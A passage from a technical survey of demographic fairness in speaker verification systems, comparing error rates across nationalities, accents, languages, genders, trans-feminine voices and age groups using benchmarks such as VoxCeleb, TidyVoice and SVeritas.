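| Mexican men | 5 | 0.58 | 0% | 9% |

Results for speakers from outside the United States were mixed. Ten of the 16 non-US groups had a detection cost above the overall figure, and six had one below it. Men from Canada, Mexico and New Zealand and women from Ireland did better than US men, although the Mexican, New Zealand and Irish groups have only five or six people each.

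The two error rates also often differ in opposite directions. UK men, UK women and Indian men all had more false accepts than US men but fewer false rejects, which suggests that all their scores are somewhat high, as with group C in the earlier invented example. A British customer would be less likely than an American man to be wrongly rejected, but an impostor of the same gender and nationality would be more likely to get into her account. Indian women and Norwegian men had higher rates of both errors than US men. The trade-off curve for Indian women lay far above the overall curve, so no threshold could have brought both their error rates down to the overall level.

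Toussaint Hutiri and Ding found the same trends on all three trial lists and with both models. The lists draw on the same people and both models were trained on the same data, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than independent tests would give. Neither model was consistently fairer. The larger model had the lower cost ratio for seven groups and the smaller model for ten.

The main limitation is the small number of speakers. Eleven of the 18 groups have 15 people or fewer, and the 11 Indian women, for example, form only 55 impostor pairs. The researchers acknowledge that some groups are too small, but point out that gaps also appeared between the larger ones. The most reliable comparison is between the UK and the United States, where the false accept rate was three to four times as high for UK speakers as for US speakers, among both men and women.

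The audit also used research models from 2020, not commercial products. Accuracy has improved a lot since then, but a lower overall error rate does not show whether the ratios between nationalities have changed.

### Why nationality is a poor stand-in for accent

A verification model receives only a recording, so nationality can affect its scores only through something in the audio, and accent is the obvious candidate. VoxCeleb's creators recorded speakers' citizenship as a proxy for accent. In *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents*, Estevez and Ferrer (2022) give several reasons why citizenship is a poor label for accent. They suggest that these problems, together with the small groups, may explain the inconsistent nationality results in the audit's 2021 forerunner.

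Many people from countries where English is not the main language speak it with a near-native accent. If half of the "German" speakers in a test sound American, the test will understate any effect of a German accent. Other people grew up in more than one country, so their citizenship is a poor predictor of how they speak.

The variety of accents within one country can also make a test too easy. In a trial list that pairs people of the same nationality, an Indian whose first language is Tamil may be paired with an impostor whose first language is Punjabi. The difference in accent makes the impostor easier to reject, so the test could miss a problem that arises when both are Tamil speakers.

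Some VoxCeleb clips are not in English, so a genuine trial may compare an interview an actor gave in Norwegian with one the same actor gave in English. Such cross-language trials tend to lower genuine scores and so raise the false reject rate. They might partly explain the 28% false reject rate among Norwegian men, but the audit did not separate trials by language.

### What happened when researchers listened to the accents

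Estevez and Ferrer built a test set, VoxAccent, from VoxCeleb recordings. They started with 35 randomly chosen speakers from each of nine countries: the United States, the UK, Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and India. For countries where English is not the main language, they listened to every speaker and dropped anyone who sounded close to native. They also dropped speakers who had grown up in more than one country, according to Wikipedia, and recordings that were very noisy or not in English. Some groups then had very few women, so they kept only men. This left 159 speakers, 17 to 19 for each accent.

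The researchers cut each recording into pieces of about 16 seconds and compared pieces from different recordings. Each accent had 1,400 to 1,800 genuine trials and 30,000 to 43,000 impostor trials. The two speakers in each impostor trial had the same accent.

The tests covered 12 systems. Each combined one of two networks for producing speaker embeddings (the older x-vector or the newer ECAPA-TDNN) with one of three back ends, trained in one of two ways. The back end turns a pair of embeddings into a score. This score was meant to be a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the recordings would be if they came from one person than if they came from two. If the scores are well calibrated, the best threshold depends only on how heavily each type of error is weighted. Estevez and Ferrer gave false accepts 95% of the weight and false rejects 5%, so the system should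 accept a speaker only when the ratio is above 19, a score of 2.94.

A system can fail at this point because it is poorly calibrated, so its scores are too high or too low for the threshold. It can also fail at discrimination, meaning that genuine and impostor scores overlap and no threshold separates them well. To distinguish the two problems, the researchers used a penalty that grows the more strongly a score points to the wrong answer. They calculated it for each accent, first with the original scores and then after the best possible shift and rescaling of that accent's scores. The second result measures discrimination, and the difference between the first and second results measures calibration.

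Discrimination remained reasonably good across accents. It differed between them, but there were so few speakers that the confidence intervals overlapped completely, and Estevez and Ferrer think most of the differences would disappear in a larger sample. Calibration was much worse for French, Italian, Spanish and Indian accents, whose impostor scores were too high. In the simplest system with x-vectors, the false accept rate for Indian-accented men was 8.63%, about ten times the rate for US men. If investigators used such a system to compare a suspect's voice with a recording of a crime, an innocent man with an Indian accent would be about ten times as likely as an innocent man with a US accent to be matched with a criminal who shared his accent.

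German and Canadian speakers were also rare in the training data, yet their results were close to those for the US and the UK, so rarity does not fully explain which accents had higher error rates. Estevez and Ferrer suggest that these two accents did well because they share many sounds with the common ones. An accent's disadvantage can also depend on the system. Australian speakers did well with x-vectors and badly with ECAPA-TDNN, although both systems were trained on VoxCeleb, perhaps because the newer network fitted the common accents too closely.

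### What balancing achieved

The other way of training the back ends gave each nationality group equal influence. Each nationality with at least 100 training speakers formed its own group, and the rest went into a single "other" group. Estevez and Ferrer grouped speakers by nationality because they had no accent labels for the training data. For the simplest back end, they weighted the samples so that large groups no longer dominated. For the other two, they trained on batches with the same number of samples from every group. They left the embedding networks unchanged.

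This removed most of the calibration error for most accents without making results worse for the common ones. The best back end, which also adjusts its calibration to the estimated recording conditions and the length of speech, came close to perfect calibration. At the same threshold of 2.94, the results for men with Indian and US accents were:

| System with x-vectors | Accent | False accept rate | False reject rate |
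|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest back end, unbalanced | Indian | 8.63% | 5.58% |
| Best back end, balanced | Indian | 0.51% | 10.8% |
| Best back end, balanced | US | 0.26% | 7.64% |

False accepts for Indian-accented men fell by a factor of 17, but false rejects nearly doubled. That is a large improvement on this test, which weights false accepts heavily. A voice assistant's owner, who mostly cares about being recognised, might prefer the unbalanced system. The balanced system also has a better back end, which accounts for some of the change.

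Estevez and Ferrer report a Fairness Discrepancy Rate of about 0.99 for the balanced systems. This index is insensitive at low error rates, so that value is compatible with a gap of about one percentage point between the false accept rates of two accents, which would be several times the false accept rate for US accents. In their table, men with an Indian accent still have about twice the false accept rate of men with a US accent, and more false rejects.

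The method is hard to apply more widely because balancing the other accents did not help with an accent missing from the training data. When the researchers removed the Indian speakers from the balanced data, performance on Indian accents fell back to the level without balancing. They suspect that a training set with many more accents might solve this, but VoxCeleb has too few speakers of most accents to test the idea.

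This experiment is also the best evidence that the original gap was not just due to which men happened to be in the sample. The test speakers and recordings stayed the same throughout, but the calibration error largely disappeared or came back depending on who was in the training data.

The public embedding networks were trained on all of VoxCeleb, including recordings of the test speakers. Estevez and Ferrer expect this to make the error rates somewhat lower than they should be, without changing the pattern. Their 2023 follow-up, listed in the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) as *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems Across Accent and Gender Groups*, added gender to the comparison.

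When a study compares different people, a difference in error rates could come from the accent or from the speakers themselves. *FROST-EMA* (2025), a small dataset of Finnish and Russian speech, avoids this problem by recording the same people speaking in several ways. In their first language, the EER was 5.17% for women and 3.33% for men. When they imitated a foreign accent, it rose to 6.50% and 3.60%. In their second language, it was 3.33% for women and 4.27% for men. These changes are small and inconsistent, which fits the finding that accent has little effect on discrimination. However, EERs calculated separately for each way of speaking do not show the calibration problem that Estevez and Ferrer found.

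### Speaking more than one language

Someone may enrol with a bank in Spanish and later call in English. The shape of their throat and mouth stays the same, but the sounds, rhythm and often the pitch of their speech change. *SVeritas* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers many kinds of difficulty, uses Common Voice to test whether models trained mainly on English can recognise people speaking other languages. It lists cross-language trials among the conditions in which accuracy fell substantially.

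The organisers of the TidyVoice Challenge, a 2026 competition on this problem, argue that earlier evaluations covered too few languages and mixed the effect of language with those of noise, microphones and speaking style. The challenge data come from Common Voice. Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues (2026), in *TidyVoice*, describe two parts: 212,617 people who recorded in one of 81 languages, and 4,474 who recorded in at least two of 40 languages. The second part allows researchers to compare recordings of the same person in different languages.

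Common Voice gives each contributor an ID, but several people sometimes record under the same one. The researchers cleaned the data with an existing speaker verification model. Within each language, they removed recordings that scored below 0.4 for similarity to a reference recording under the same ID. They also dropped 433 of the 4,907 multilingual IDs (about 9%) because the recordings in different languages seemed to come from different people.

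The cleaning can make differences between groups look smaller than they are. A low score may mean that two people shared an ID, or that the model failed to recognise one person. In the second case, the filter removes an error that an audit should count. If the model recognises speakers of some language poorly, the filter removes more of their difficult recordings. Baali and colleagues similarly warned that the filter in an earlier Common Voice benchmark might remove heavy accents and noisy recordings.

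Even after this cleaning, some languages had very high error rates. In trials where both speakers used the same language, a large network pretrained on celebrity and other YouTube speech had an overall EER of 2.74%, and a smaller one had 3.34%. But the large network's EER was 29.51% for Odia, a language of eastern India. It was 26.67% for Czech and 15.43% for Kabyle, a Berber language of Algeria. An EER this high means that genuine and impostor scores overlap heavily, so changing the threshold would not fix the errors. With English accents, by contrast, the systems could still tell speakers apart.

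After further training on 141,623 Common Voice speakers, the equal error rate (EER) fell to 0.87% for Odia, 1.57% for Czech and 0.37% for Kabyle. Farhadipour and colleagues conclude that training on many speakers enabled the model to recognise voices regardless of language, but they warn that some languages had very few trials. The amount of training audio in a language explained only about 24% of the variation in EER between languages.

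The model could also have improved by learning something about Common Voice itself. A volunteer's clips often share a microphone, so a model can do well by recognising the microphone as well as the voice. A smaller network trained only on this data had an EER of 0.39% on Common Voice but 11.14% on the basic VoxCeleb1 list. Farhadipour and colleagues respond that the extra training also helped on CANDOR, a set of English conversations, where the large network's EER fell from 2.97% to 1.60%. But the people in those conversations met online, presumably each on their own device, so recognising the microphone could help there too. The extra training made the large network worse on VoxCeleb, where one person's clips come from many videos, raising its EER from 0.30% to 0.53% on the basic list.

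### The TidyVoice challenge

According to the *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026), teams received recordings of 4,474 multilingual speakers in 40 languages for training and development. The final test had 2,200 other speakers and included 38 languages absent from those recordings. Teams could use almost any other data, but nothing else from Common Voice. They did not know which language they were scoring.

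The organisers' baseline, a 34-layer network, had an overall EER of 3.07% on the development speakers. They broke this down by whether the two recordings in a trial were in the same language. The right-hand column shows the same breakdown for one of the entries, on the final test list that included both familiar and new languages:

| Genuine trials | Impostor trials | Baseline, development set | One team's entry, final test |
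|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | Different languages | 0.88% | 6.77% |
| Different languages | Different languages | 1.79% | 7.08% |
| Same language | Same language | 2.97% | 8.63% |
| Different languages | Same language | 5.19% | 8.93% |

On the development set, the baseline did best when a change of language always meant a change of speaker, and worst when the genuine speakers switched language and the impostors did not. The EER was nearly six times as high in the worst case as in the best. Farhadipour and colleagues conclude that the system relied partly on language to decide who was speaking. A bilingual customer who enrolled in one language and calls in the other would therefore be more likely to fail the check, and an impostor who speaks the language she enrolled in would be more likely to pass.

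*Simple Language Normalization Wins* (Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026) describes the entry in the right-hand column, which attempts to remove the effect of language from the embeddings. For each person recorded in two languages, the method averages their embeddings in each language and subtracts one average from the other. The difference should reflect the language more than the person. The method then finds the 30 directions, out of 256, in which these differences are largest and deletes them from every embedding. This lowered the EER from 2.70% to 2.18% on the development set. The relative improvement was smaller on the final test, where the EER fell from 8.92% to 8.40%. Hosseini-Kivanani says the system ranked at the top of the leaderboard, but its scores match those of the 28th-place entry in the official results.

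Its breakdown shows that switching language was not the main difficulty in the final test. The error rate in the worst case was only 1.3 times that in the best case, and even the best case, at 6.77%, was worse than any of the baseline's results on the development set. Hosseini-Kivanani attributes the rise in errors to language mismatch, but that doesn't explain why errors also rose in trials where the genuine speakers used the same language in both recordings. New languages, new speakers and differences in the recordings are all possible causes. Wrong speaker labels cannot explain much of the rise, because another team had an EER of 1.39% on the same trials.

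According to the official results of the TidyVoice Challenge, 42 teams took part. The final test had two lists, one that included languages from the training data and one with only new languages:

| Entry | List with familiar and new languages | Only new languages |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 1.39% | 1.95% |
| Second place | 2.21% | 2.99% |
| Fourth place | 2.46% | 4.45% |
| Tenth place | 3.64% | 9.16% |
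| Baseline | 9.06% | 11.60% |

The winning entry cut the baseline's EER by more than 80% on both lists, so high error rates in unfamiliar languages are not inevitable. But 40 of the 42 teams did worse when all the languages were new. Some of that difference may come from the lists containing different trials.

*Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), whose scores match the fourth-place entry, gives a more direct comparison. The team trained w2v-BERT 2.0, the large multilingual speech model, on several collections of speaker data. When the last stage of training combined these collections with the challenge data, the EER was 3.06% on the list of the challenge's languages and 4.34% on the list of supposedly new languages. When the last stage used only the challenge data, with an added penalty for embeddings that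 revealed the language, the EER fell to 2.96% for the challenge's languages but rose to 5.02% for the others. The team notes that the larger collections may have contained some of the supposedly new languages.

The official results page gives no error rates for individual languages, and many of the languages have too few speakers for a reliable one. The Mozilla Data Collective, which distributes the test data, lists 120 speakers of Ukrainian, 24 of Vietnamese, two of Uzbek and one of Cantonese. Impostor trials within a language need at least two speakers, so Cantonese can have none. In the development data, English makes up about 23% of the recordings, while Hausa, Yoruba and Upper Sorbian have fewer than 100 recordings each, so a system could fail for speakers of those three languages with almost no effect on its overall EER.

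### Difficult conditions and gaps between groups

Some of the highest recent error rates for accented speech come from OpenSVBench, a benchmark that Shangguan and colleagues published in October 2026. Its accent and dialect trials come from GLOBE, a collection of English in accents from around the world, and 3D-Speaker, a Chinese collection that includes regional dialects. The strongest of the 18 public models had EERs of about 20% to 22% on these trials, and the average for all 18 was 24.76%. Of the benchmark's 11 kinds of condition, only changes of genre, such as from an interview to singing or drama, had a higher average EER, at 27.36%.

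These figures show that current models have great difficulty with the accent and dialect trials. They do not measure a gap between groups, because the benchmark combines all the accents in each source into one EER. An EER of 20% could mean that every accent has a rate of about 20%, or that some have 5% and others 35%. The benchmark also has no matching set of trials with standard accents, recorded in the same way, to show how much of the error comes from accent. Shangguan and colleagues say that their categories do not isolate causes, since the sources also differ in language, recording equipment and speaking style.

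A single error rate for "accent" depends heavily on whose accents are in the test and how they were recorded. A model trained on 3D-Speaker had an EER of 12.0% on that collection's dialect trials and 28.89% on GLOBE. The 18 models' rankings on the two sources agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.55.

Kamel and colleagues report an average EER across 12 models of 10.9% for native speakers of English and 17.9% for non-native speakers. But the native speakers came from Common Voice and the non-native speakers from L2-ARCTIC, so differences in the recordings or in the choice of trials could produce some or all of the gap. Kamel and colleagues therefore present the comparison as a description of the two datasets and not as an effect of accent.

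## Do the systems work less well for women than for men?

Comparisons of women with men usually include far more speakers than comparisons of nationalities. Both groups also tend to come from the same collection, so differences in recording conditions are less of a problem. The results still conflict. Most early tests had higher error rates for women. Some recent tests show no gap or a small one in women's favour, but another has one of the largest gaps against women.

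### The 2013 mobile evaluation

The most one-sided result comes from an evaluation that the Idiap Research Institute ran on mobile phone recordings. *The 2013 Speaker Recognition Evaluation in Mobile Environment* (Khoury, Vesnicer and colleagues, 2013) gives the results of 12 systems that universities and companies submitted. The clips averaged about eight seconds of speech, and some had less than two. The systems compared women only with women and men only with men.

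All 12 systems did worse for women. Their error rates averaged 16.8% for women and 11.9% for men, where the error rate is the average of the false accept and false reject rates at thresholds the teams had to set in advance using other speakers. Women and men had separate thresholds, so a shared threshold can't have caused the gap. Women's error rate was 49% higher than men's when the ratio is calculated for each system and then averaged. One team later found a bug that affected two of the systems, and with the corrected figures the difference falls to 40%.

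The agreement between the 12 systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same 20 women and 38 men. Suppose only the false reject rates differed, by the same five percentage points. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's attempts, as assumed earlier, the standard error of that gap would be about 4.5 points, so a single system's result could easily be chance. The recordings the teams used to tune their systems offer a better check, since they came from 18 other women and 24 other men. On these, 11 of the 12 systems had a higher EER for women, but the average excess was only 26%. The exception was the system from the Czech company Phonexia, with an EER of 8.4% for women and 9.6% for men.

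The database had 100 men and 52 women. The part set aside for training was even less balanced, with 37 men and 13 women, and Khoury and colleagues suggested that the shortage of women might explain the gap. In the systems of the four teams that added training data from elsewhere, women's error rate was on average 19% higher than men's, compared with 64% in the other eight (51% after the bug fix). The shortage probably contributed to the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. A team from the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid trained the first stage of its system on about 1,300 speakers of each gender and still had an error rate of 17.9% for women and 15.4% for men. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding complain that researchers attributed the 2013 gap to unbalanced training data and did not investigate further.

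### The NIST evaluations

Early results on NIST's telephone recordings were also better for men. In 2011, Senoussaoui and colleagues presented a system that works without knowing the speaker's gender. On telephone calls from NIST's 2010 evaluation, its EER was 1.81% for men and 2.47% for women, which is 36% higher. Women outnumbered men in this kind of data. According to *Speaker discrimination in humans and machines* (2020), the recordings from five NIST evaluations between 2004 and 2010 and part of an older telephone collection include 3,408 women and 1,832 men.

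NIST used to study this question directly. *Performance factor analysis for the 2012 NIST speaker recognition evaluation* (Martin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) examined the speaker's sex as one of five factors that might affect accuracy. Later reports contain less about it. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes a test with 139 women and 43 men in which no trial paired a woman with a man. NIST calculated the detection cost separately for women and men and averaged the two, so a system could not score well by working only for the larger group. The published breakdowns cover language, type of recording and training data, but not gender.

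The same is true of *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2022), which covers a telephone competition that began in 2020. The abstract of Singer, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, lists factors such as the amount of enrolment speech, the language and the number of people talking, but not gender. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding observe that researchers seem to have stopped reporting results for subgroups when the field adopted deep neural networks.

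One team did publish such a breakdown for the 2024 evaluation. Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, in *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, built two combined systems, one using only the training data that NIST prescribed and the other using additional data. The recordings are telephone calls and videos in Tunisian Arabic, French and English. The figures come from versions that the team improved after the evaluation had ended. The detection costs are on the normalised scale, where refusing everybody scores 1:

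| System | Speakers | EER | Lowest possible cost | Cost at the preset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed data | Men | 5.60% | 0.517 | 0.588 |
| Prescribed data | Women | 5.60% | 0.471 | 0.495 |
| Additional data | Men | 3.31% | 0.301 | 0.341 |
| Additional data | Women | 3.44% | 0.305 | 0.320 |

The first system had the same equal error rate (EER) for women and men, and the second had nearly the same. But at the preset threshold, the first system's detection cost was 19% higher for men than for women. Part of this difference comes from calibration, because using the preset threshold instead of the best possible one raised the detection cost by 14% for men and 5% for women. These results come from one team, so they don't show whether the other entries behaved the same way.

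### VoxCeleb, read speech and a clinical trial

In tests on celebrity speech, systems mostly work better for men, though some of the gaps are small. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2024), its organisers' review of the competition, compares two models on pairs from the 2019 test, and both did better on pairs of men than on pairs of women. The organisers call the gap "not huge" and assume it arises because men are the majority in the training set. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding's 2022 audit also found a higher detection cost for women than for men among US, UK, Canadian and Indian speakers. In the 2024 test by Hutiri, Patel and colleagues, women's EER was only 5% higher than men's.

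Two studies suggest how women's and men's scores differ. In *SVEva Fair*, Toussaint and Ding noticed that more of women's genuine trials had unusually low scores, which leads to false rejects. According to *Inclusive Speaker Verification with Adaptive thresholding* (2021), women's impostor trials can also score higher. Its model needed a threshold of about 0.34 for women and 0.30 for men to keep false accepts at 1% on same-gender pairs from VoxCeleb1. With a shared threshold of 0.30, more than 1% of women's impostor trials would be accepted. Raising the threshold to 0.34 would fix that but increase men's false reject rate from 1.2% to 1.9%.

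The main exception is the test by Jin and colleagues, in which women's EER was half of men's. Their trial list probably included impostors of the other gender, which makes a test easier but hardly explains so large a gap. *Disjoint Mapping Network for Cross-modal Matching of Voices and Faces* (2018) includes a calculation of this effect for a system that can recognise only a speaker's gender, in a test where half the impostor pairs mix genders. The system rejects every mixed pair and accepts a random two thirds of same-gender pairs, genuine or not. It therefore rejects one third of genuine speakers and accepts one third of impostors, giving an EER of 33% even though it cannot tell any two women or any two men apart. Including mixed pairs thus makes any difficulty a system has in telling women apart less visible in its EER.

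Outside VoxCeleb, the results vary even more. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Automated Speaker Verification* (2023) uses recordings from clinical trials in Alzheimer's disease. The researchers compared equal numbers of men and women, and matched the two groups on average age and average score in a standard cognitive test. This matching matters because dementia could affect the voice, so a group with more severe symptoms might be harder to recognise for that reason alone. The model still recognised men more accurately.

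*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), a report on a competition for software that disguises voices, found a far larger gap. The organisers used a verification system to test the disguises, and first ran it on undisguised speech. Its EER on that speech was 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men, a factor of 22. They conclude that verifying men is "inherently easier". One system on one test set can't support such a general claim, and the equal EERs in the 2024 NIST data count against it. The *FROST-EMA* results also count against it, because among its Finnish and Russian speakers, women had a higher EER than men in their first language but a lower one in their second.

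### Twelve models without a common direction

For InterBias-SV, the September 2026 benchmark, Kamel and colleagues tested 12 models on women and men from Common Voice, first on clean recordings and then with added noise. On clean speech, the direction of the difference varied by model, with nine models having a lower EER for women and three for men. The average EER was 11.0% for women and 11.7% for men.

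Those averages are high because five of the 12 are general speech models that were not trained to tell speakers apart. These five also had the three largest gaps, which were up to 3.5 percentage points and all in women's favour. Among the seven models trained for speaker recognition, five did better for women and two for men, and no gap was larger than 1.1 points. Some gaps were only 0.1 or 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance with 5,000 trials per group. All 12 models also used the same collection of voices, so the count of nine to three is weak evidence about women and men in general.

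Kamel and colleagues then added three kinds of noise at three levels: plain hiss (Gaussian noise), environmental noise and crosstalk, meaning other people talking. They give the level as a signal-to-noise ratio. At 25 decibels (dB) the speech is about 300 times as powerful as the noise, at 15 dB about 30 times and at 5 dB about three times. The last column below is the average size of the gap, whichever gender it favours:

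| Condition | Women's average EER | Men's average EER | Average size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 11.0% | 11.7% | 0.9 points |
| Hiss, 25 dB | 13.9% | 14.1% | 1.9 points |
| Hiss, 15 dB | 13.9% | 14.6% | 1.3 points |
| Hiss, 5 dB | 15.9% | 18.0% | 2.2 points |
| Environmental, 25 dB | 13.1% | 14.7% | 1.8 points |
| Environmental, 15 dB | 17.1% | 18.7% | 2.3 points |
| Environmental, 5 dB | 20.1% | 20.0% | 1.3 points |
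| Crosstalk, 25 dB | 16.7% | 16.2% | 1.2 points |
| Crosstalk, 15 dB | 27.0% | 23.6% | 4.9 points |
| Crosstalk, 5 dB | 34.7% | 34.4% | 2.8 points |

The gap was larger in all nine noisy conditions than in clean speech, but this may be due to the smaller number of trials rather than noise making the systems less fair. Each group had only 555 trials per noisy condition, compared with 5,000 in clean speech, and Kamel and colleagues warn that a smaller test can produce larger gaps by itself. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce an average gap of about half a point with 5,000 trials and 1.5 to 2 points with 555, assuming that women and men are equally easy to recognise, half the trials are genuine and all of them are independent. Most of the noisy gaps are about the size expected with 555 trials. The gap also didn't grow steadily as any of the three noises became louder.

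Crosstalk at 15 dB is the one condition where the gap is clearly too large for this explanation. Women did worse in that condition, and slightly worse at the other two crosstalk levels. This experiment can't establish whether background voices cause more errors for women. In the code published with the benchmark, crosstalk and environmental noise come from the same folder, and the program substitutes hiss if the files are missing. That code may not be the version that produced the results, and the records don't show which sounds the recordings contained. The program could also replace one model with another without recording the change, so the 12 names may not stand for 12 different models. Kamel and colleagues conclude only that neither gender was consistently worse served in their results.

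### The findings side by side

The table leaves out the 2011 result on NIST data and *FROST-EMA*. Figures are for women first, then men.

| Study | Year | Speech | Impostors | Measure and result | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoury and colleagues | 2013 | Mobile phone recordings | Same gender | Mean of the two error rates, 12 systems: 16.8%, 11.9% | Men |
| *Inclusive Speaker Verification with Adaptive thresholding* | 2021 | VoxCeleb1 | Same gender | Threshold for 1% false accepts: 0.34, 0.30 | Men have fewer false accepts at a shared threshold |
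| Toussaint Hutiri and Ding | 2022 | VoxCeleb1-H | Same gender and nationality | Relative detection cost, US speakers: 0.92, 0.84 | Men |
| Jin and colleagues | 2022 | VoxCeleb1 | Probably mixed | EER: 0.69%, 1.39% | Women |
| *Factors Affecting the Performance of Automated Speaker Verification* | 2023 | Alzheimer's trials | Same gender | Accuracy in matched groups | Men |
| Hutiri, Patel and colleagues | 2024 | VoxCeleb1-I | Same gender and nationality | EER: 3.76%, 3.58% | Men, slightly |
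| *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* | 2024 | 2019 challenge test | Same gender | Accuracy of two models | Men |
| Villalba and colleagues | 2024 evaluation | Telephone calls and videos | Same gender | EER: 5.60%, 5.60%; cost at preset threshold: 0.495, 0.588 | Equal by EER, women by cost |
| *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* | 2026 | Undisguised speech | Same gender | EER: 8.8%, 0.4% | Men |
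| Kamel and colleagues | 2026 | Common Voice, clean | Probably same gender | Average EER, 12 models: 11.0%, 11.7% | Women in nine models, men in three |

When a system has to tell people of the same gender apart, error rates have more often been higher for women than for men. A simple count of studies overstates this pattern, because four of the ten rows use VoxCeleb1 and so share many speakers. But the phone recordings, the clinical trials and the VoicePrivacy test use other speakers and also show higher error rates for women.

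The size of the gap is much less consistent than its direction. It ranges from almost nothing to a factor of 22, and two of the most recent tests show no gap or a slight advantage for women. The largest gap in the table is also recent, so newer models have not reliably removed the gap. The type of recording doesn't distinguish the tests where women fared worse from those where they didn't. On NIST data, women had the higher EER in 2010 and the same EER as men in one 2024 system, but the speakers, languages and models all changed in between. The evidence is too mixed to assume that a particular product works less well for either gender.

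### Speakers whom two labels leave out

All of these comparisons sort people into women and men, which leaves out people who are neither. The sorting also hides an assumption built into the models that a person's voice stays roughly the same. Many trans women deliberately change theirs. Those who want a more feminine voice need surgery or training, because feminising hormone therapy does not alter the voice.

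Netzorg, Cote and colleagues (2024), in *Speech After Gender*, tested how far trained speakers can move away from their own voice profile. Three trans-feminine voice teachers, all co-authors, recorded themselves at low, medium and high settings of pitch, resonance (which depends on the shape of the throat, mouth and nose) and weight (a buzzing or rumbling quality that comes from how the vocal folds vibrate). Two of the teachers recorded all 27 combinations, and the third left out two to avoid vocal strain. In each voice they read six sentences that clinicians use to assess speech, for a total of 14.5 minutes.

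The researchers ran two public versions of ECAPA-TDNN on the recordings, one from NeMo and one from SpeechBrain. Both have an EER below 1% on VoxCeleb1, but on the teachers' voices the EER was 21.52% for NeMo and 29.00% for SpeechBrain. On VCTK, a collection of read English that neither model had trained on, the EERs were 0.64% and 1.26%, so unfamiliar recordings alone don't explain the high error rates on the teachers' voices.

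To see where the errors arose, Netzorg and colleagues counted the steps between two voices, from zero to six, where moving from low to medium on one quality is one step. When one teacher produced both voices, the models' accuracy fell towards zero as the distance increased, and at the largest distances they almost always judged the voices to be two people's. When the voices came from two teachers, the models did worst if the settings were similar. So a speaker with this much control could be refused by her bank after changing her voice, and might be more easily confused with someone who had chosen a similar voice.

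People found the task difficult too. The researchers gave listeners 200 pairs of clips, where guessing would be right half the time. Six crowdworkers were right 59% of the time. The teachers, who had never heard each other's voices before the project, each judged pairs from the other two and were right 63% of the time. The crowdworkers consistently attributed voices more than three steps apart to different people. The teachers knew how flexible a voice can be but still did no better than chance on the most distant pairs.

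The models' accuracy was about 78%, much higher than the listeners', but the researchers calculated it over all possible pairs instead of the balanced set of 200. If that means every pair of clips, about two thirds of the pairs came from different speakers, and a system that always answered "different" would have scored 67%.

Software that guesses gender from a voice had similar trouble. Netzorg and colleagues trained two classifiers on the models' embeddings, which identified the gender of VCTK speakers with 97.0% and 99.1% accuracy. For each of the three teachers, the classifiers' estimates ranged from almost certainly female to almost certainly male. Raising pitch and resonance from low to high lowered the average estimated probability of a male voice from 0.61 to 0.32 with one toolkit and to 0.25 with the other. This is a problem for audits that infer gender labels from the audio. In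 NIST's telephone challenge, a neural network assigned the gender labels, and NIST checked by ear only the speakers whose recordings had received conflicting labels. A trans woman whose voice the network consistently classified as male would have counted as a man in the results.

The EERs of 21.52% and 29.00% come from three experts who were deliberately producing extreme voices, and all the impostor trials involve just three pairs of people, so the figures are not error rates for trans people in general. The more common case is probably someone who enrols, trains her voice over months or years, and then speaks in her new voice every day. She could enrol again once her voice had settled, but until then a system might reject her more and more often. Researchers would need recordings of the same people throughout their training to measure this. Netzorg and colleagues knew of only two other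 public collections of trans and gender-diverse speech, and say that work on such collections has focused on differences between speakers.

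## How does accuracy change with age and illness?

Age and illness alter most people's voices sooner or later. This raises two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether a system makes more errors for people of a certain age, such as 75-year-olds who enrol today. The other is whether it stops recognising people as they age after enrolling. A system could work as well for newly enrolled 75-year-olds as for anyone else and still reject a 75-year-old who enrolled at 60. Enrolling again would fix that rejection, but it wouldn't help if the system made more errors for 75-year-olds in general.

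### Adults of different ages

The most detailed figures by age come from SVeritas, the 2025 benchmark by Baali and colleagues. It covers six models. ECAPA-TDNN, ReDimNet, MFA-Conformer and TitaNet are speaker recognition models, and the other two are versions of WavLM, a general speech model. The researchers sorted speakers by gender and age group, and paired them only with people in the same group. The larger of their two tests used Common Voice. These are the EERs for two of the models:

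| Age | Speakers (women, men) | ECAPA-TDNN, women | ECAPA-TDNN, men | ReDimNet, women | ReDimNet, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teens | 112, 112 | 14.1% | 5.0% | 13.8% | 4.5% |
| Twenties | 582, 582 | 5.4% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Thirties | 240, 240 | 4.7% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Forties | 140, 140 | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Fifties | 110, 126 | 5.5% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Sixties | 49, 57 | 11.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
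| Seventy and over | 17, 69 | 6.6% | 12.0% | 1.6% | 8.9% |

The accuracy gap between male and female speakers changes direction irregularly with age. With ECAPA-TDNN, teenage girls had nearly three times the EER of teenage boys, but women in their twenties did better than men of the same age. Women did much worse than men among speakers in their sixties and much better among those seventy and older. All four speaker recognition models show these reversals, but they were tested on the same speakers. The two WavLM models had EERs between 16% and 32% in every group.

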